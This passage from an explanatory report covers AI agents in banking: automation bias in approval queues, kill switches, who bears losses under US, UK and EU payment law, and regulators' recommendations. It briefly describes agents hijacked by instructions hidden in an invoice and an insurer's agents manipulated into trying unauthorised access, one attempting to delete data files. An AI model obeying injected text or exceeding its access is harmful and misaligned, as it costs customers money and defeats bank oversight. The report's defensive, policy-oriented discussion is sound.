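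Some evidence from web browsers suggests that people pay less attention to a kind of warning that is usually a false alarm. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections but less than a quarter of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites. The connection warnings often appeared on harmless sites.

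An approval queue at a bank could create the same habit. Suppose an employee reviews 400 agent-proposed payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, or two in a five-day week. Spending 30 seconds on each payment would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. An employee who approved every payment without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would look very efficient.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% named it the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, ahead of badly designed incentives at 27%. These figures are opinions, not measured error rates. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, argued in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that training cannot remove the bias and that banks must design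 their systems around it.

People are more likely to catch an error when they can compare the agent's request with information the agent didn't write. A prompt that says only "Pay the builder £240?" gives a customer no reason to object. A better screen would say that the account is new, show its number, and warn that the name on it doesn't match the builder's. The bank's software should fill in those details from its own records, because a hijacked agent would describe the payment as routine. AP2's trusted screen follows the same principle.

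According to Berchem, Breeden argued in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. A customer with 30 regular bills might sensibly approve only new payees, unusually large amounts and changes to limits. But thieves can study those rules and keep each payment small and familiar-looking.

A bank can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting false payments in their queues, much as airports test X-ray screeners by adding fake images of weapons to scans of bags. It could plant 20 a month in a reviewer's queue, with software that prevents them from going out. If the reviewer caught only eight, the bank could estimate that human approval was stopping about 40% of the errors it was meant to stop.

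### How many banks can shut an agent down?

The claim that 72% of US banks lack a kill switch or a way to report AI failures, which Wang and Saxena repeat, comes from the same Wolters Kluwer survey. The figure adds together two answers:

- About 38% of respondents, or 87 people, chose regulatory reporting of an AI failure.
- About 34%, or 79 people, chose kill-switch protocols.

American Banker reports that the question asked where the respondent's bank was *least prepared*, and Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) also refers to "weakest preparedness". The 34% could therefore include respondents whose banks have a usable switch but are better prepared in other areas, and exclude respondents whose banks have no switch but who chose reporting instead. The respondents were individuals, so the percentages are not necessarily shares of banks.

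The company's press release describes the 34% less carefully, as having no kill-switch protocols, and American Banker's headline extends the claim to 72% of banks. The survey supports only the narrower conclusion that many people working on AI in banks regard shutdown and reporting as weak points. It cannot establish how many banks are able to stop a faulty agent.

Besides a shutoff switch, a bank needs someone with the authority to use it. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, warn that few banks can name the person with authority to stop a faulty system. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services. Chabria independently made a similar point to American Banker, adding that a bank needs to decide what triggers a shutdown, what to fall back on, and who will notify the regulator and customers, and then rehearse the whole plan.

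An agent may act too fast for a person to stop it in time. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that an agent might take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds. At that rate, it would take 6,000 before an employee who needed two minutes to reach the switch could stop it. Software would have to halt the agent when it crossed a preset limit and let a person decide whether to restart it.

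Stopping an agent completely can do damage if it is in the middle of screening payments for fraud. Meghji recommends a series of steps, each more severe than the last. For an agent that sends payments, a bank might first limit it to a few payments a minute, then block new payees, then require staff approval for each payment, and only then switch it off. At the last step, the bank would also need to cancel the agent's access keys and review queued payments, because turning off a model doesn't cancel a standing order it has already created.

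A bank cannot turn off a customer's agent that runs on another company's computers, but it can cancel a permissioned connection. If the customer shared a password instead, the bank may have to lock the whole account until the customer proves who they are and sets a new password. Mills reports that banks are planning how to recover from such an incident, including how to restore customers' access quickly.

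## Who pays for an agent's mistakes, and what do regulators require?

Under payment law in the US, the UK and the EU, the bank usually refunds a payment that the customer did not authorise, and the customer usually bears the loss on one that they did. When an agent sends money to the wrong place, it can be unclear which rule applies, because the customer authorised the agent but may never have seen the payment.

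Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with people and conventional software in mind. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US retail banks, noted in *Agentic AI Payments* that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss first if a company other than the bank ran the customer's agent.

| Case | US | UK and EU |
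|---|---|---|
| A thief hijacks the agent, which sends the thief money | The bank or the customer, depending on a disputed exception | Probably the bank, though the rules fit awkwardly |
| The agent misreads its instruction | The customer, or often the shop for a credit-card purchase | The customer |
| The agent gives unsuitable advice | The customer, who may have a claim against a regulated firm | The customer, who may have a claim against a regulated firm |

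Customers are in a stronger position when the bank runs the agent, because the bank chose the model and its tools and cannot blame another company for the agent's mistakes.

### When a hijacked agent pays a thief

Suppose the customer in the earlier invoice example is American, and the hijacked agent sends the thief $240. Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit.

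If the $240 payment meets that definition, a customer who reports it promptly should get nearly all of it back. The limits, as Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains them, depend on when the customer reports the problem:

- The customer loses at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it.
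- The limit rises to $500 if they take longer.
- If they wait more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first such payment, there is no limit on later losses that an earlier report would have prevented.

The customer may owe nothing if no card or login was lost or stolen. Being careless does not raise the limits on what the customer owes, and the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

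However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave an "access device", such as a card or login, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to an older version of the official commentary, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, the customer is "fully liable" if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds their authority. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the device by fraud or robbery.

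A hijacked agent falls between those two examples. The customer gave the login to the agent willingly, and the thief never obtained it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats an agent like a person who has received the login, and calls the division of losses between customer and bank "largely settled". The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether the exception covers agents at all, including hijacked ones.

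Goodwin's reading fits an agent that oversteps its instructions better than one under a thief's control. The thief chose the account, and the customer never authorized the thief. But a bank could argue that the agent sent the request with a login the customer supplied, and that the bank had no way to detect the hidden text.

The agent's supplier might also owe a refund. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, Regulation E also covers a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A supplier that did both would have some of a bank's duties even if it held no deposits.

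Businesses get less protection. According to Goodwin, if a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a payment between a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent in which neither company records which agent acted and under what authority, so they would have little evidence to settle a later dispute.

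In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer normally loses no more than £35, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024, a separate scheme has covered many scams in which a fraudster tricks a consumer into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunding up to £85,000, and the customer may have to pay the first £100.

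For the £240 invoice, a British customer would get back at least £205 if the payment was unauthorised and at least £140 if it was a scam covered by the second scheme. But that scheme protects consumers who were deceived, and here the thief deceived only the software. If appointing the agent also counted as authorising the payment, the customer might get nothing under either set of rules. A customer who checked the invoice and approved the payment on screen would have a clearer claim under the scam rules than one who never saw it.

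EU law has a similar refund rule, which limits the customer's share of the loss to €50. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a regulation that would also require refunds when a fraudster pretends to be the customer's own bank. The fake notice in the earlier invoice also claimed to come from the customer's bank, but it fooled only the agent.

In both the UK and the EU, companies that start payments from customers' accounts at other firms normally need a licence. If such a company makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. This arrangement suits agents well because the customer does not have to work out whose software failed. It helps less if the agent logged in with the customer's password.

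### When an authorised agent misreads its instruction

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a builder's 10% deposit on a £2,400 job, but the agent sends the full £2,400. The builder then goes out of business. The bank sent the amount the agent requested, and no one stole the money.

In the US, the customer would probably bear the loss because the agent exceeded its authority while using access the customer had given it. UK and EU law lead to much the same result. The bank carried out the order it received, so the customer has to try to recover the £2,160 overpayment from the builder or the agent company.

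If the bank's own agent made the mistake, the customer would have a much better claim against the bank. Regulation E treats both unauthorised and "incorrect" transfers as errors. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary finding, which it can sometimes extend, and 45 days to reach a final resolution. These deadlines apply whether a clerk or a model made the error. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly underwrite agents' mistakes.

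The shop can bear the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase by credit card. US customers can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers who merely dislike an agent's choice to dispute charges on these grounds. The card issuer credits the customer after investigating, in practice at the shop's expense.

The hardest dispute is between the customer and the agent company. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the customer's stated limits but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. The outcome would depend on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A signed mandate could prove only the limits the customer stated.

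Even customers with a good case may not find it worth pursuing. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium noted that legal fees can be substantial and that most contracts for online tools contain arbitration clauses that restrict group lawsuits. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, which gives a paying customer some protection regardless of the contract's terms. But there is no established standard for how carefully an agent should interpret a word such as "deposit".

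The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a customer could not use it to recover the overpayment. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. On 11 November 2026, it proposed a Digital Fairness Act with an article on consumer contracts made by AI agents, according to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes. The proposal, which is not yet law, would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control their agents, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

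### When an agent gives unsuitable advice

A customer who follows bad advice authorises the purchase, so the payment rules don't cover the loss. The customer bears it first and has to claim it back from whoever gave the advice.

US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Regulated firms in the UK and EU must check that a personal recommendation is suitable. EU rules make explicit that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this check, so a bank can't defend an unsuitable recommendation by saying that its model made it.

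The customer may also run out of time to complain. British customers can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six years of the event, or within three years of when they should reasonably have known there was a problem, if that is later. In the earlier example of a fund that charges an extra 1%, the customer would be only about £780 worse off after six years and may not have noticed. By then, a record of the agent's advice would be important evidence.

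The law is less settled when the advice comes from a general assistant. In the US, a broker that only carries out a customer's own order has not necessarily recommended it. Foster and Sherman (2026), both Democratic members of Congress, led a letter to the SEC that cited brokerage platforms' disclaimers that they do not supervise, recommend or audit outside agents. If the AI company isn't a registered adviser either, the customer may find that neither company accepts an adviser's duties.

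### Duties that apply before anything goes wrong

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The harm that an instruction hidden in an invoice can cause is by now foreseeable. A bank would struggle to show that it had met the duty if it let its own agent add a payee without checking an account number received by email.

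The duty applies to the regulated firm, so it doesn't bring every AI company under the FCA's supervision. Customers can't sue for a breach of the duty itself, but the ombudsman can take a breach into account and the FCA can punish the firm. Under the senior managers regime, firms must also make named executives responsible for particular areas of the business. If an agent causes harm in one of those areas, the regulator can ask whether the executive took reasonable steps to prevent it. Blaming the model is a weak defence, but an executive who tested the system properly may have done nothing wrong.

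The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires US brokers to enforce credit and capital limits and to check for orders that appear to be errors. The broker must control these limits and checks directly, so it cannot leave them to a customer's agent. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million in 2013 over its runaway orders. UK and EU firms that trade by algorithm have comparable duties to test their systems and limit their orders.

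If an agent put a customer's entire $1,700 into a worthless share because of a fake headline, the order would easily pass the broker's checks.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for financial services apply to systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. They don't cover an agent that only pays bills, recommends funds or trades shares. These rules, which include human oversight and record-keeping, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't determine who compensates a customer when an agent makes a bad payment.

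### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation on 10 June, proposed 12 practices for financial firms. None is binding. The report warned that agents may take illegal or unauthorised actions that people find difficult or impossible to reverse. Its suggestions for controlling agents included the following:

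- Give each agent its own identifier and only the access its task requires.
- Define which actions are forbidden and which need a person's approval.
- Require one or two people to approve payments above a set value, and restrict agents' direct access to payment systems.
- Record the agent's important intermediate steps, the tools it used and the outcome.
- Investigate reviewers who approve everything, as well as those who overrule the agent so often that it may be badly designed.

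The board accepted that people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. It suggested that other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable.

The final report, published on 15 October, included more on agents, documentation and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices stayed voluntary. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

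Voluntary practices can still have legal consequences. Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms have met their existing obligations. But the practices are written for financial institutions, so they do little to govern an assistant that a customer gets from a technology company.

National supervisors have also mostly applied existing duties to new systems. The June report cites 2026 publications by authorities in Germany, Australia, Canada and the UK on managing cyber and IT risks from AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggested in its 2026 annual oversight report that firms track agents' actions, monitor their access to systems and decide where a person should step in.

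### Thirteen questions for the US securities regulator

Seven House Democrats signed Foster and Sherman's letter of 23 June 2026 about brokers that let customers connect agents to their trading accounts. Robinhood had opened its platform to outside agents less than a month earlier. The signatories asked for answers to 13 questions by 31 July.

| Subject | What the members of Congress asked |
|---|---|
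| The SEC's part in the launch | Did it consult brokers and AI firms (1)? Did it give any formal approval or guidance (2)? Has it analysed whether particular models can comply with securities law (9)? |
| Protections | What guardrails does it require or recommend (3)? Do these include limits on funding, positions and order sizes, trade approvals, logs and a way to settle disputes (5)? |
| Responsibility | What liability do AI developers have (4)? Does using an outside agent reduce the broker's duties (6)? When must an agent or its developer register (7)? Must they act in the user's best interest (8)? |
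| Customer data | What rules limit developers' use or sale of it (10)? |
| Wider risks | Has the SEC evaluated herding and market manipulation (11)? Has it assessed agents acting on false information, rumours or prompt injection (12)? |
| New law | Does the SEC have enough authority, or does Congress need to act (13)? |

The answers to the sixth and seventh questions matter most for unsuitable advice, because together they would settle whether the broker, the developer or neither has to protect the customer. The letter also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' software, which it withdrew in 2025. In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) could find no public reply to the letter by 13 August.

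### Would new rules help?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules want the law to set the result a firm must achieve, whatever tools it uses. The GFMA's *Comment on the Financial Stability Board's Consultation Report* (2026), from a trade association for large financial firms, argued for principles rather than detailed rules. The Consumer Bankers Association said immediate changes to the law "may be unnecessary" and suggested that the industry write its own network rules, as card companies did. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that provide agentic payments to register, authenticate the customer's instruction and keep records.

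Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Breeden said in June that the length of the software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. A rule written for this year's agents might fit next year's badly. By contrast, the US law behind Regulation E dates from 1978 and still applies after the arrival of online banking.

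*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) found that existing practices in online commerce "appear robust" against agents' mistakes. For instance, an agent's purchase fails if it exceeds the customer's credit limit. Such limits can stop large errors, but neither the $240 theft nor the badly timed flight would exceed most people's limits.

Critics reply that rules about people's decisions leave gaps when software decides. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, argues that when liability is unclear, no single party has enough reason to invest in comprehensive security. In September 2025, the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules and senior managers' responsibilities apply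 to AI.

The three cases partly support each side. For the hijacked agent, the existing refund rules would work well if regulators clarified, in what could be a page of guidance, that a thief's control of an agent makes a payment unauthorised. The bank would then have a strong reason to check new payees, but the agent company would have less reason to secure its model unless the bank could recover the refund from the company.

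The existing rules are fairly clear about who pays when an agent misreads an instruction, but many customers would dislike the answer. Requiring the agent company to refund such errors would encourage it to have the agent ask more questions before paying. Goodwin similarly argues that having customers review a shop's terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. A refund rule would also have to distinguish an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind, or honest customers would pay for false claims through higher prices.

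The advice case supports technology-neutral rules as long as a regulated firm gives the advice. With general assistants, the gap is that the rules don't cover every company whose assistant gives advice, however good that advice is. Regulators could close this gap by requiring any company that gives personal investment recommendations to register, without writing separate rules for AI.

None of these cases involves harm across firms, where the critics' argument is strongest. In the simulated crash described earlier, no agent had more than about $30,000 of shares to sell. An order of that size would pass most brokers' checks, and each customer's agent might have had a defensible reason to sell. If the agents were spread across 20 brokers, every broker could meet its duties to its own customers and the market could still crash. The Financial Stability Board lists such correlated behaviour among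 the risks of AI, but its 12 practices are for individual firms, which cannot see what other firms' agents are about to do.
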